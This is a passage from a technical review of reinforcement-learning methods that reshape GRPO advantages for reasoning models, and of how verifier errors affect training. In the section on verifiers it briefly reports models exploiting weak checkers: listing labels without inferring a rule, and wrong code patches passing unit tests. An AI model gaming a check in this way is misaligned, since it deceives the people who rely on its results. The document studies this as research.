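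When every response in a group is incorrect, all the advantages stay at zero. ExTra handles these groups separately, through *prefix regeneration*. It picks the partial solution with the lowest average token entropy, and the policy continues from there in a later batch.

Hu and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B and averaged results over six mathematics benchmarks:

| Training | $\gamma$ | Pass@1 | Pass@16 |
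|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | – | 47.1% | 66.4% |
| Novelty bonus only | 1 | 51.1% | 70.6% |
| Regeneration only | 0 | 48.0% | 65.2% |
| Both | 0.5 | 48.2% | 68.2% |
| Both | 1 | 52.0% | 73.2% |
| Both | 5 | 41.6% | 60.9% |

The gated bonus alone added 4.0 points at Pass@1 and 4.2 at Pass@16, so it accounts for most of the improvement. On a second model, Nemotron-1.5B, the full method gained only 1.0 and 2.6 points over GRPO. Training cut responses off at 4,096 tokens, while testing allowed 31,744. A similar mismatch may have weakened GRPO in the ProGRPO experiments.

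The choice of novelty measure also mattered. With regeneration switched on, Pass@16 was 73.2% with a bonus based on embeddings, 68.2% with one for unusual four-word sequences, and 67.9% with one for responses to which the policy assigned low probability. The last of these is the closest to ProGRPO's confidence term. However, embeddings added about 200 seconds to every training step.

### An oversized bonus does harm even with the gate

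Giving the bonus only to correct responses doesn't stop it from hurting performance when it is too large. The clearest evidence is the last row of the table, where $\gamma = 5$ and the model did worse than with plain GRPO on both measures, even though incorrect responses received no bonus in any of these runs. Yao and colleagues saw the same thing on a smaller scale when they raised their coefficient to 0.05.

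Hu and colleagues conclude that novelty should complement the reward for correctness and not dominate it. A small example shows one way that a dominant novelty bonus can reduce accuracy. Suppose a policy gives one reliable correct solution 60% of the time, with another 30% of its probability spread over many unusual correct solutions and the remaining 10% over many wrong answers. With exact averages, GRPO gives every correct response an advantage of 0.33. If the reliable solution has a novelty of 0 and the unusual ones 0.3, then at $\gamma = 5$ the unusual solutions gain 1.5 each, which raises the average advantage to 0.45. The reliable solution is now below average, so training suppresses it even though its advantage is still positive.

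The update rule determines where the reliable solution's lost probability goes. The natural gradient moves it to the unusual correct solutions, and accuracy rises. The plain gradient barely changes the scores of responses with negligible probability, so the lost probability spreads over all other responses in proportion to their current probability. A quarter of it goes to wrong answers, and accuracy falls. At $\gamma = 1$, however, the average advantage is only 0.09, and the reliable solution keeps gaining probability.

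This calculation leaves out a further risk with language models. Some unusual solutions are correct by luck or use a method that rarely works. The gate depends only on whether the sampled response is correct, so such a response still earns the full reward, and with a large $\gamma$ it can outweigh several sound but familiar ones.

### Could ProGRPO use a gate?

A gate that applied ProGRPO's term only to correct responses would restore the full penalty on unconfident errors. It might not make ProGRPO safe, however, because it would also make the choice of reference important. The reference confidence cancels on average when every response receives it, but not when only correct responses do.

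Suppose $\alpha = 0.3$, the prompt confidence $c(x)$ is 0.25 and correct responses have an average confidence of 0.65. The gated term $\alpha(c(x) - c(y))$ would lower the average advantage of correct responses by 0.12 and leave incorrect ones unchanged, which slows the growth of accuracy by up to 6% in the natural-gradient model. The gated term $\alpha(1 - c(y))$ would instead raise that average by 0.105. The second term did worst in Li and colleagues' ungated tests, but a gate would stop it from reducing the penalty on incorrect responses, so the best reference for the ungated method may not be the best for a gated one.

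A gated bonus can't reward a solution that the policy hasn't produced. On the hardest prompts, where new approaches would be most valuable, most groups contain no correct response and so receive no bonus. The gate also relies entirely on the verifier, so a wrong answer marked correct gets the bonus too. Like GRPO, the gated bonus doesn't distinguish between wrong answers. In a group with one correct response, a promising attempt that fails at the last step and a page of nonsense both get an advantage of −0.38.

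## Should every incorrect response be penalised equally?

GRPO penalises every error in a group equally, but several methods vary the penalty, either between responses or between parts of one response. Most of them penalise confident errors more than uncertain ones. The policy will probably repeat a confident error, which takes probability away from correct solutions. An uncertain error may be an early attempt at a method that works, and a heavy penalty could end those attempts before one succeeds.

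### ACE: errors that training has made more likely

*Overconfident Errors Need Stronger Correction* (February 2026) proposes ACE, short for Asymmetric Confidence-aware Error penalty. For each incorrect response, ACE computes a *confidence shift*, which compares the policy with the reference model from before training:

$$s(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

It then multiplies the response's GRPO advantage by a factor that grows with the shift:

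$$\tilde A = A\,\big(1 + \alpha\,\text{Softplus}(s)\big), \qquad \text{Softplus}(s) = \log(1 + e^{s}).$$

Softplus is close to zero when $s$ is very negative and close to $s$ itself when $s$ is large. Correct responses keep their ordinary advantage. With the default $\alpha = 1$, the paper's three kinds of error fare as follows in a group of eight:

| Kind of error | Shift | Probability compared with the reference model | Multiplier | Advantage, 1 correct of 8 | Advantage, 7 correct of 8 |
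|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 2 | 7.4 times as high | 3.13 | −1.18 | −8.27 |
| Exploratory | 0 | Unchanged | 1.69 | −0.64 | −4.48 |
| Self-correcting | −3 | One twentieth | 1.05 | −0.40 | −2.77 |
| Any error under GRPO | – | – | 1 | −0.38 | −2.65 |

The paper describes ACE as leaving exploratory errors largely untouched, but ACE raises their penalty by 69%. No error gets a lighter penalty than under GRPO.

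The shift measures how much more likely an answer has become relative to the reference model, not how confident the policy is in it. Suppose the reference model gave one wrong answer 90% of the time and the policy now gives it 95% of the time. The shift is only 0.05, so ACE treats the answer as exploratory. Another wrong answer has gone from 0.1% to 1%, a shift of 2.3, and gets a much heavier penalty, although the policy gives it far less often. ACE therefore targets errors that training has encouraged and mostly doesn't apply the extra penalty to misconceptions the model already had.

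The training algorithm divides the shift by the number of tokens so that long responses don't get extreme values. A 500-token response with a total shift of 2 then has a shift of 0.004 and a multiplier of 1.695, compared with 1.693 for no shift. A shift of 2 per token is impossible for most text, because the reference model already gives most tokens a probability near 1. If the reference model's average log-probability is −0.37 per token, the shift can't exceed 0.37 and the multiplier can't exceed 1.90. So ACE as trained mostly raises every penalty by around 70%, with modest differences between errors.

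### What Theorem 1 shows

Theorem 1 relates ACE to a penalty that one could add to the training loss:

$$R(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\,|A^-(x)| \sum_{y\ \text{incorrect}} \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\text{Softplus}\big(s(y)\big)\Big],$$

where $A^-(x)$ is the GRPO advantage of an incorrect response to prompt $x$. For large positive shifts, $R$ is close to a KL divergence from the reference model that counts only overconfident errors. An ordinary KL penalty also holds back correct responses that have become more likely.

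Both $\pi_\theta$ and the shift depend on the parameters, so the gradient of $R$ has two parts. One comes from lowering the probability of incorrect responses, and the other from lowering the Softplus factor directly. ACE detaches the factor, so it keeps only the first part. By the theorem, the extra update from ACE equals $-\alpha \nabla_\theta R$ plus a residual that cancels the second part. For shifts between 1 and 3, the weights in the residual are 31% to 56% as large as those in the part ACE keeps, so ACE is noticeably weaker than the full penalty.

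This identity describes what ACE computes, given unlimited fresh samples, a fixed $A^-(x)$ and no division by length. It doesn't show that the update preserves correct solutions. According to a second theorem, ACE improves the gradient's signal-to-noise ratio when $\alpha$ is small, but the decisive inequality is verified only for a model in which the quantities are Gaussian and linearly related.

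### How much of ACE's gain comes from picking out overconfident errors?

The paper trained each model five times per method. The table gives average Pass@1/Pass@32 on MATH-500:

| Model | Untrained | GRPO | GRPO with ACE | DAPO | DAPO with ACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 63.0% / 93.5% | 73.4% / 91.3% | 74.2% / 94.3% | 74.5% / 94.6% | 75.1% / 96.1% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 60.2% / 90.6% | 69.4% / 88.6% | 70.1% / 91.1% | 70.8% / 90.4% | 71.2% / 91.6% |
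| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 48.1% / 84.8% | 52.9% / 79.3% | 54.1% / 81.5% | 54.3% / 80.4% | 55.4% / 82.1% |

On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, adding ACE to GRPO raised Pass@32 by three points, to slightly above the untrained model's score, and barely changed Pass@1. The confidence intervals at Pass@32 are about ±0.5 points, so the gain is unlikely to be noise. But DAPO without ACE did just as well, and the Llama model stayed below its untrained score with every method.

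The paper attributes the gain to selective pressure on overconfident errors, and reports fewer of these under ACE at every checkpoint. Its entropy measurements support that explanation less well. Entropy fell much more slowly with ACE than with GRPO over the first 20 training steps. But the policy starts out equal to the reference model, so at first every shift is zero and ACE makes every penalty 1.69 times as large. Uniformly heavier penalties act like a higher baseline, and in the bandit experiments of Chung and colleagues, a higher baseline kept the policy trying other actions for longer.

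An ablation that replaced Softplus with $\max(0, s)$ gives better evidence of selectivity, because this function changes the penalty only when the shift is positive. Pass@32 was then 93.1%, so 1.8 of the 3.0 points remained without the general increase in penalties. The opposite control, a GRPO run with every penalty multiplied by 1.69, is missing.

Stronger correction eventually costs accuracy. At $\alpha = 5$, Pass@1 fell to 72.4%, a point below GRPO, and Pass@32 to 92.0%.

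### Where can a wrong response still recover?

ACE gives every token of an incorrect response the same penalty. *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure* (Yeo, Kang and colleagues, September 2026) argues that a failed response contains both points where the policy was stuck and points where it might still have succeeded.

They tested this by restarting responses partway through. For each of two models, they chose 20 competition problems that the model had solved in 6 to 14 of 32 attempts, and took two correct and two incorrect responses to each problem. In each response, they found two nearby stretches of 32 tokens, one with high entropy and one with low entropy. They cut the response off just before each stretch, had the model write 64 new continuations, and counted how many reached the right answer.

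| Original response | Model | Restarted before a low-entropy stretch | Restarted before a high-entropy stretch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Qwen3-4B-Base | 57.8% | 39.0% |
| Correct | Qwen3-8B-Base | 62.5% | 41.8% |
| Incorrect | Qwen3-4B-Base | 7.0% | 16.3% |
| Incorrect | Qwen3-8B-Base | 3.2% | 15.9% |

Two continuations starting before a low-entropy stretch typically agreed for 28 to 30 of their first 32 tokens, while those starting before a high-entropy stretch diverged after four to seven. Both kinds of stretch were near the middle of the responses on average, so their position doesn't explain the difference.

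The direction of the result is plausible, but the figures for incorrect responses are uncertain. They come from 40 failures per model. When Yeo and colleagues later drew new failures and restarted them before low-entropy stretches in the same way, the 4B model succeeded 15.9% of the time and the 8B model 10.5%, far above the 7.0% and 3.2% in the table. Adding a sentence such as "Wait, let me reconsider this step" raised those rates to 25.8% and 17.4%. Even a stuck response can therefore recover if something makes the policy depart from its usual continuation.

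In one of their examples of getting stuck, the problem asks for the minimum of $x^4 + 4y^2 + 4z^4$ when $xyz = 2$. Of 32 responses, 28 applied the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means, and all 28 failed. Many wrongly replaced $x^4y^2z^4$ with $(xyz)^4$. But the same inequality gives the correct minimum, 16, if one first splits $4y^2$ into $2y^2 + 2y^2$. Penalising every token equally therefore discourages the use of the inequality as well as the false substitution.

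### Moving the penalty within a response

The training method of Yeo and colleagues, EAPO (Entropic Advantage Policy Optimization), gives each token its own share of the response's advantage. It rescales token entropy to a number $h_t$ between 0 and 1, where 0 is the 10th percentile of the batch or below and 1 is the 90th or above. The token's advantage is then

$$\tilde A_t = A\,w_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\pm\kappa h_t}}{\text{mean of } e^{\pm\kappa h_u} \text{ over the tokens } u \text{ of the response}},$$

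with a plus sign for correct responses and a minus sign for incorrect ones. Uncertain tokens therefore get most of the reinforcement in a correct response and the least penalty in an incorrect one. The weights are always positive, so no token's advantage changes sign, and they average one within a response. With the default $\kappa = \log 4$, no token gets more than four times the weight of another.

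Suppose four of the eight responses in a group are correct, and a fifth of the tokens are uncertain ($h_t = 1$) while the rest are confident ($h_t = 0$). An incorrect response's advantage of −1 becomes −0.29 at the uncertain tokens and −1.18 at the confident ones. A correct response's advantage of +1 becomes +2.50 at the uncertain tokens and +0.63 at the confident ones. Cheng and colleagues' entropy bonus also reduces the penalty at uncertain tokens, but leaves it nearly unchanged at confident ones.

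When training lowers the probability of one token, the other tokens gain that probability. According to Proposition 2 of the paper, which covers a single gradient step on the logits at one position, a stronger penalty concentrates the distribution over the other tokens more on those that were already likely. A lighter penalty should help because it causes less of this concentration.

In the geometry problem, suppose the policy chooses between four methods and a response that used coordinates turns out wrong:

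| Method | Before | Step of size 0.5 | Step of size 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates (penalised) | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Similar triangles | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| Vectors | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Trigonometry | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Under the full penalty, similar triangles gain almost everything that coordinates lose, and trigonometry gains nothing. Half the penalty leaves the choice more open, which matters most if the failure came from a later arithmetic slip rather than from using coordinates. However, the proposition doesn't cover which methods work. If coordinates really were a bad choice, a lighter penalty just delays the correction.

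EAPO can also make training depend much more on correct responses, even though the average advantage stays the same. A reward or penalty changes the sampled token's logit in proportion to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the token's probability, so it barely moves a token with probability 0.99. If the uncertain fifth of the tokens have probability 0.5 and the rest 0.99, EAPO reduces the total push against the sampled tokens of an incorrect response by 64%, and makes the total push in favour of those in a correct response 2.4 times as large.

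In the run that Yeo and colleagues plotted, EAPO kept more entropy than GRPO late in training, whereas training on positive advantages alone sped up collapse for Jin and colleagues. The difference is presumably that EAPO reinforces choices about which the policy was still uncertain.

### Results for EAPO

The table gives average accuracy/Pass@32 over six mathematics benchmarks. RLRT, a rival method, compares the policy with a teacher that has privileged information.

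| Model | Untrained | GRPO | Cheng and colleagues' term | RLRT | EAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 18.7% / 48.9% | 24.5% / 50.4% | 25.4% / 53.4% | 27.2% / 56.9% | 31.0% / 61.3% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 23.8% / 54.7% | 26.8% / 52.2% | 27.3% / 52.9% | 33.1% / 62.7% | 34.0% / 65.6% |

EAPO's gains are smaller on models that already reason well. For Qwen3-4B, average accuracy was 70.4% with GRPO and 72.4% with EAPO. Training was also short, at 1,600 prompts with eight responses each, so EAPO may partly be speeding up learning rather than raising the accuracy a model can eventually reach. On the 4B base model, the improvement held up over three runs, with AIME 2024 accuracy averaging 20.2% with EAPO and 12.8% with GRPO. The standard deviation was 0.7 points for each.

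Yeo and colleagues also trained the 4B base model with all nine combinations of where to reinforce and where to penalise. This is the paper's most useful experiment because everything else stays fixed.

| | Penalty mainly on confident tokens | Even penalty | Penalty mainly on uncertain tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement mainly on uncertain tokens | 31.0% / 61.3% | 26.7% / 53.8% | 25.4% / 52.1% |
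| Even reinforcement | 26.1% / 51.3% | 24.5% / 50.4% | 22.9% / 50.0% |
| Reinforcement mainly on confident tokens | 24.0% / 49.8% | 23.1% / 48.6% | 22.6% / 47.8% |

Moving only the penalty towards confident tokens raised accuracy by 1.6 points and Pass@32 by 0.8. On the 8B model, the gains were 3.8 and 7.3 points. So a lighter penalty on part of a wrong response helps by itself, although moving the reinforcement helped more on both models.

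The penalty also seems to reduce the confident failures it targets. Yeo and colleagues sorted the untrained model's failures by entropy at the main decision points, then checked how often each trained model repeated the strategies behind the confident, low-entropy failures and failed again. The rate was 34.0% with GRPO, 33.9% with Cheng and colleagues' term and 23.6% with EAPO.

However, low entropy only roughly indicates where the mistake is. Most of the low-entropy tokens in a failed solution are routine algebra that correct solutions also need, and EAPO penalises them slightly more than GRPO does. Deng and colleagues found that penalising steps that also appear in correct responses can make those responses less likely.

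Training is also sensitive to the choice of signal. When Yeo and colleagues replaced entropy with the negative log-probability of the sampled token, training reward fell to zero. A policy can sample an improbable token at a position where it is nearly certain, and this variant then treats the position as one where the policy was uncertain.

### Counting repeated wrong answers

For problems with a short final answer, a more direct way to find the errors a policy keeps making is to count them. *Leveraging Error Diversity in Group Rollouts for Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, May 2026) introduced Error Diversity Advantage Shaping (EDAS), which sorts the incorrect responses in a group by their final answer and penalises common wrong answers more heavily than rare ones.

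If a share $p_k$ of the $N_w$ incorrect responses give the same wrong answer as response $i$, EDAS adds

$$\Delta_i = 0.4\,S\,\frac{-\ln p_k - H}{\ln N_w}$$

to the response's advantage. $S$ is the average size of the penalties, and $H$ is the average of $-\ln p_k$ over the incorrect responses, so the adjustments sum to zero. If several responses fail and all give the same answer, each penalty rises by 20% instead.

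Suppose two of ten responses are correct and the other eight are wrong: five answer 9, two answer 41 and one answers 0. GRPO gives each wrong response an advantage of −0.50. EDAS changes this to −0.54 for the answer 9, −0.45 for 41 and −0.39 for 0.

Liu and colleagues limit the adjustment to half the original advantage, which guarantees that no error's advantage becomes positive. With plain binary rewards, the adjustment never reaches this limit. All errors in a group then start with the same penalty, and the fraction in the formula lies between −1 and 1, so the adjustment is at most 40% of that penalty, and EDAS in effect multiplies the penalty by between 0.6 and 1.4.

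Counting answers avoids a weakness of confidence scores, which measure how predictable one wording was. Ten differently worded solutions that all give the wrong answer 9 count as the same error. The method assumes that responses with the same wrong answer made the same mistake, and a check using a language model as judge mostly supported this. In 94% of 127 problems, pairs of responses with the same wrong answer were more likely to share a root error than pairs with different wrong answers.

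On seven mathematics benchmarks, adding EDAS to DAPO raised average accuracy from 47.8% to 54.1% for Qwen3-8B, from 51.8% to 53.7% for Qwen3-4B, and from 27.1% to 37.0% for Qwen3-4B-Base. With plain GRPO on Qwen3-8B, the gain was only 1.6 points. On programming tasks, where the method sorts errors by the type of failure Python reports, the average gain over DAPO was 1.5 points.

### Learning from groups with no correct response

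ACE, EAPO and EDAS all scale an existing penalty, so they do nothing when every response in a group is wrong, because every GRPO advantage is then zero. Such groups are common. In *Don't Waste Mistakes*, Feng, Jain and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 16 responses per prompt. Nearly 45% of groups had no correct response early in training, and about 35% still had none at the end.

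Their method, LENS (Likelihood Estimation with Negative Samples), starts from a classification problem. Suppose a question has two correct answers, and an ideal policy gives each half the time. Dividing the policy's probability for an answer by $D = 0.5$ then gives 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, so one can read the result as the estimated chance that the answer is correct. Fitting this estimate to the verifier's marks by maximum likelihood gives each correct response a weight of 1 and each incorrect one a weight of

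$$-\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{D - \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}.$$

A wrong answer with probability 0.40 gets a weight of −4, and one with probability 0.05 gets −0.11. An ordinary statistical method therefore penalises confident errors more heavily, without a separate argument about exploration.

To adapt the method to language models, Feng and colleagues use the geometric mean of each response's token probabilities. In an all-incorrect group, they set $D$ to twice the largest such mean. They divide the resulting penalties by the group size, subtract the group's average and multiply by 0.25.

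Subtracting the average gives the less confident errors a positive advantage. Suppose eight of 16 incorrect responses have a mean token probability of 0.9 and the other eight have 0.8. The formula gives the confident ones an advantage of −0.0016 and the others +0.0016. With no correct response in the group, these sign flips only shift weight from some errors to others. They are also tiny, since no advantage in such a group can reach 0.016 in either direction, while the lightest GRPO penalty in a mixed group of 16 is 0.26.

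In mixed groups LENS keeps every sign, because dividing the penalties by the group size keeps the group's average reward above zero.

Over two training runs, LENS raised the Llama model's Pass@1 on the MATH test set from 54.1% to 56.6%, and its Pass@16 from 72.7% to 75.3%. Qwen-2.5-3B gained 1.5 and 1.8 points respectively. In an ablation on different training data, changing only the all-incorrect groups raised Llama's Pass@1 from 56.9% to 58.1% and its Pass@16 from 82.8% to 83.4%. Feng and colleagues conclude that much of the improvement comes from those groups. This conclusion needs replication because each variant was run only once and the weights were so small.

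### How heavy should penalties be overall?

How to divide the penalty among errors is a separate question from how much total weight errors should have. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) tested an extreme weighting in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*. As Feng and colleagues summarise it, Zhu's team gave incorrect responses a reward of −1 and correct ones 0, and training on these penalties alone could beat standard methods on Pass@k at large $k$. Jin and colleagues' similar run beat GRPO at Pass@64 but not at Pass@1.

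Plain GRPO sits in the middle. The positive and negative weights in each group cancel exactly, a property known as *implicit advantage symmetry*. It affects the responses that a group doesn't contain. In a softmax policy with a separate logit for each response, a plain gradient step of size $\eta$ changes the logit of an unsampled response $j$ by

$$\Delta z_j = -\frac{\eta\,\pi_j}{G} \sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i.$$

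When the weights cancel, the logits of unsampled responses don't change. If penalties outweigh reinforcement, the sum of the weights is negative and the logit of every unsampled response rises. Heavier penalties therefore encourage the policy to try responses it didn't just sample. Some of these are undiscovered correct solutions, but others are errors, and the logits rise most for responses that were already likely.

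Gu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Advantage Modulation Calibrates Entropy Dynamics in RLVR*, let the two sides vary separately. Their method, AsymGRPO, uses the group's accuracy $p = K/G$ and two exponents:

$$A_{\text{correct}} = \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{\beta_{\text{pos}}}, \qquad A_{\text{incorrect}} = -\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{\beta_{\text{neg}}}.$$

Setting both exponents to 0.5 gives GRPO, and setting both to 0 gives every correct response an advantage of +1 and every incorrect one −1, whatever the prompt. The best setting found was 0.9 for correct responses and 0.4 for incorrect ones.

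| Correct responses (of 8) | GRPO, correct / incorrect | AsymGRPO, correct / incorrect | AsymGRPO, total reinforcement / total penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.65 / −0.38 | 5.76 / −0.46 | 5.76 / 3.21 |
| 4 | 1.00 / −1.00 | 1.00 / −1.00 | 4.00 / 4.00 |
| 7 | 0.38 / −2.65 | 0.17 / −2.18 | 1.21 / 2.18 |

This favours reinforcing the rare correct responses on hard prompts and suppressing the remaining errors on easy ones. Much of the effect comes from giving hard prompts more weight. The gap between correct and incorrect advantages, which determines the exact average update, doubles when one response in eight is correct and shrinks by about a fifth when seven in eight are.

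Gu and colleagues also tested the penalty alone by starting from fixed weights of +1 and −1 and raising only $\beta_{\text{neg}}$, which makes penalties lighter on hard prompts and heavier on easy ones. At 0.5, accuracy on Qwen3-4B rose from 53.7% to 54.5%, and correct responses gained more probability with each update. At 0.75, where the penalty is only −0.23 when one response in eight is correct, correct responses gained less probability than with the fixed weights. Gu and colleagues infer that very light penalties keep the policy from escaping its common errors on hard prompts.

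They then reversed the dependence, so that errors got the heaviest penalties on hard prompts. Entropy rose, but accuracy fell below GRPO's and declined late in training. The reversal also changed the balance between penalties and reinforcement, since in a group with one correct response the penalties then total 18.5 and the reinforcement is 2.65.

AsymGRPO averaged 59.4% over five mathematics benchmarks on Qwen3-4B, compared with 56.5% for GRPO and 58.8% for GRPO with a raised clipping limit. Slightly raising $\beta_{\text{neg}}$, from 0.4 to 0.5, lowered AsymGRPO's average to 56.6%, which erased nearly all of its gain over GRPO. The grid search also chose the best setting by benchmark accuracy, so some of the gain may come from picking the best of many runs.

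### Multiplying a penalty and adding to it

ProGRPO's added confidence term and ACE's multiplier both favour less confident errors over more confident ones, though they define confidence differently. ProGRPO adds the same amount whether the penalty is −0.38 or −2.65, whereas a multiplier changes both penalties by the same percentage. A positive multiplier can't turn a penalty into a reward, even without a cap, as in EDGE-GRPO. An added term needs a cap or a small enough coefficient to guarantee this.

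An error that keeps its negative advantage can still gain probability if that advantage is above the group's average. The table returns to the earlier group of eight, with one correct response, six confident errors and one unconfident error:

| Method | Correct | Six confident errors | Unconfident error | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 2.65 | −0.38 | −0.38 | 0 |
| ProGRPO's term, $\alpha = 1$, group mean as reference | 2.50 | −0.43 | +0.07 | 0 |
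| ACE, shifts of 2 and −3 | 2.65 | −1.18 | −0.40 | −0.61 |
| ACE, shifts of 0.1 and −0.1 per token | 2.65 | −0.66 | −0.62 | −0.24 |

In the third row, the unconfident error's advantage is negative but well above the average. If these eight responses were the whole policy, each with probability 12.5%, a natural-gradient step of size 0.1 would raise that error's probability to 12.7%. The same step would raise the correct response to 17.2%, compared with 16.2% under GRPO, because the confident errors lose so much probability. With the small per-token shifts in the last row, which are closer to what ACE uses in training, the unconfident error's advantage is below the average, so it loses probability like the other errors.

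## What happens when the verifier accepts an incorrect response?

Correctness gates and heavier penalties both depend on the verifier's mark. The verifier can mistakenly mark an incorrect response correct (a *false acceptance*) or a correct response incorrect (a *false rejection*).

A right final answer reached by wrong reasoning is harder to classify. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, counts it as a false acceptance if the reward is supposed to reflect valid reasoning. Cheng and colleagues' model gave such an answer when it reached 236 from a list of integers that broke the problem's conditions. Such cases are more common when the answer is easy to guess. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a blind guess has a one in a thousand chance of being right, compared with one in four on a four-option question.

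Some shortcuts get past the verifier far more reliably than guessing. Gupta and Joshi describe a logic benchmark in which the model must infer a general rule from labelled examples, but the checker tests only the labels. Models trained with RLVR often listed the labels without finding a rule, and one model did this on up to 74% of hard tasks.

### Error rates in mathematics and code

Gupta and Joshi collected these measurements from separate studies:

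| Verifier and material | False acceptances | False rejections |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checkers, mathematics | At most 1% of accepted answers | 7–14% of correct answers |
| Rule-based checkers, general science | – | 42–65% of correct answers |
| One rule-based checker, MATH-500 | None | 10.4% of correct answers |
| One language-model verifier, MATH-500 | 33.6% of wrong answers | 16.2% of correct answers |

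When rule-based checkers make mistakes, they mostly reject correct answers written in an unexpected form. Four configurations of widely used checkers accepted between 54% and 95% of the same set of rewritten answers, all mathematically equivalent to the reference. *TinyV* (2025) traces most false rejections to ordinary words in the response or the reference answer.

Unit tests for code tend to make the opposite error and accept wrong programs. An automated attacker found a wrong patch that passed the tests on 28.5% of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs. That figure measures how many tasks have a loophole, not how often an ordinary policy uses one. Stricter tests also make mistakes. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) examined 2,821 programs that had earned a reward during training but failed a larger set of tests, and confirmed only 48% as wrong.

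Most of the diversity experiments described so far used mathematics problems, where a rule-based checker rarely accepts a wrong final answer. Their success is therefore weak evidence that a gated bonus is safe for code or for tasks that a language model grades.

### A rare error gets the same bonus as a rare solution

Suppose three of eight responses are correct and the verifier also accepts a fourth that is wrong. With $K=4$ accepted responses out of $G=8$, GRPO gives all four an advantage of 1.00. ExTra, the method of Hu and colleagues, then adds each accepted response's novelty, multiplied by a coefficient, to its advantage. If the coefficient is 1, the three correct responses, each with a novelty of 0.2, get 1.2. The wrong response, with a novelty of 0.6, gets 1.6, which is a third more.

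The table shows what happens to the response with novelty 0.6 in each case, if the verifier accepts three of the other seven.

| The response is | Verifier's mark | GRPO | With the novelty bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Accepted | 1.00 | 1.60 |
| Wrong | Accepted | 1.00 | 1.60 |
| Correct | Rejected | −0.77 | −0.77 |
| Wrong | Rejected | −0.77 | −0.77 |

The bonus is meant to raise the advantage of rare valid solutions, and it raises the advantage of a rare error by exactly the same amount when the verifier accepts it. Most of the harm comes from the verifier's mistake, which raises the wrong response's advantage by 1.77. The bonus adds another 0.60.

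Whether the bonus helps on balance depends on what share of the novel accepted responses are valid, and that share is lowest on hard prompts. Suppose a verifier accepts every correct response and 2% of wrong ones. If the policy is right 40% of the time, wrong responses make up 3% of those accepted. If it is right 10% of the time, they make up 15%, and at 1% they make up 66%. Most of the bonus could therefore go to wrong responses on the prompts where a new method would be most valuable.

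Plain GRPO has some protection against rare false acceptances, because it favours whichever accepted response is already more likely. Suppose the triangle solution in the geometry problem contains a mistake that the verifier misses. Plain GRPO then improves the policy by cutting that solution's probability from 10% to 4%. A bonus strong enough to make it as likely as the correct solution would leave the policy wrong half the time. A method that prevents diversity collapse therefore also removes this protection.

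Novelty may also become a worse guide as training continues. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) model GRPO under random verifier errors. In their model, correct responses concentrate on the most likely method while incorrect ones spread out evenly. If real training behaves this way, a falsely accepted error will usually look more novel than a correct response.

Even with a capped bonus, an accepted error can get a considerably larger advantage than ordinary solutions. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) standardises novelty scores among the accepted responses, limits the resulting bonus to 20% of the reward for a correct answer, and adds it before computing advantages. With the four novelty scores above and GRPO's standardisation, the ordinary solutions would get an advantage of 0.88 and the error would get 1.33, about 50% more.

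False rejections cause the opposite problem. A valid solution in an unusual format gets −0.77 instead of 1.60, and a gate can't correct this. ProGRPO's ungated term would reduce that penalty if the policy was unsure of the response, which gives some protection against false rejections.

### How much random error can training tolerate?

Rad and colleagues summarise a verifier by the share of correct responses it accepts minus the share of wrong responses it accepts:

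$$J = 1 - f_{\text{accept}} - f_{\text{reject}},$$

where $f_{\text{accept}}$ is the false-acceptance rate and $f_{\text{reject}}$ the false-rejection rate. A perfect verifier has $J=1$, and one that marks at random has $J=0$. In their model, accuracy rises towards 100% whenever $J$ is positive and falls whenever it is negative. Above the threshold, errors only slow learning down. They found the same boundary when they trained Qwen2.5-3B to write Python with artificial errors in the marks.

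Verifier errors can harm training in practice well before $J$ reaches zero. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3-8B on MBPP, a set of short Python problems, and sometimes reversed every test result in a group. The average test score stayed within one point of clean training when they reversed up to 20% of groups, and within about two points at 30%. At 40%, the average score dropped substantially and Pass@1 fell from 81.4% to 75.6%. Pass@16 still matched the clean run, so noise at this level reduced reliability more than coverage.

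Reversing the results of single responses did more damage than reversing those of whole groups. At a rate of 10%, the best score fell from 0.900 to 0.864, though this comparison rests on only two noisy runs. Reversing a whole group's results reverses all its advantages, so at a reversal rate of $p$, the average advantage over many groups is only scaled down by a factor of $1-2p$. Reversing one response's result also changes the group's mean and standard deviation, which alters the advantages of the other responses.

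Tolerance for incorrect rewards also varies between models. In work that Gupta and Joshi review, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on MATH-500 when rewards were reversed on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% without noise, while Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when rewards were reversed on 30%. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) proves that random errors can also lower the final performance that training reaches, though the policy still improves on its reference model. Gupta and Joshi attribute the conflict between this result and that of Rad and colleagues partly to the KL penalty, which stops the policy from moving all the way to the best answer.

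False acceptances seem to be worse than false rejections. In Rad and colleagues' experiments at $J=0.3$, the final score was 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances. Without noise, it was 20.8.

A gated bonus changes the threshold. For the idealised natural-gradient learner of the earlier sections, combining Rad and colleagues' result with the average bonus gives

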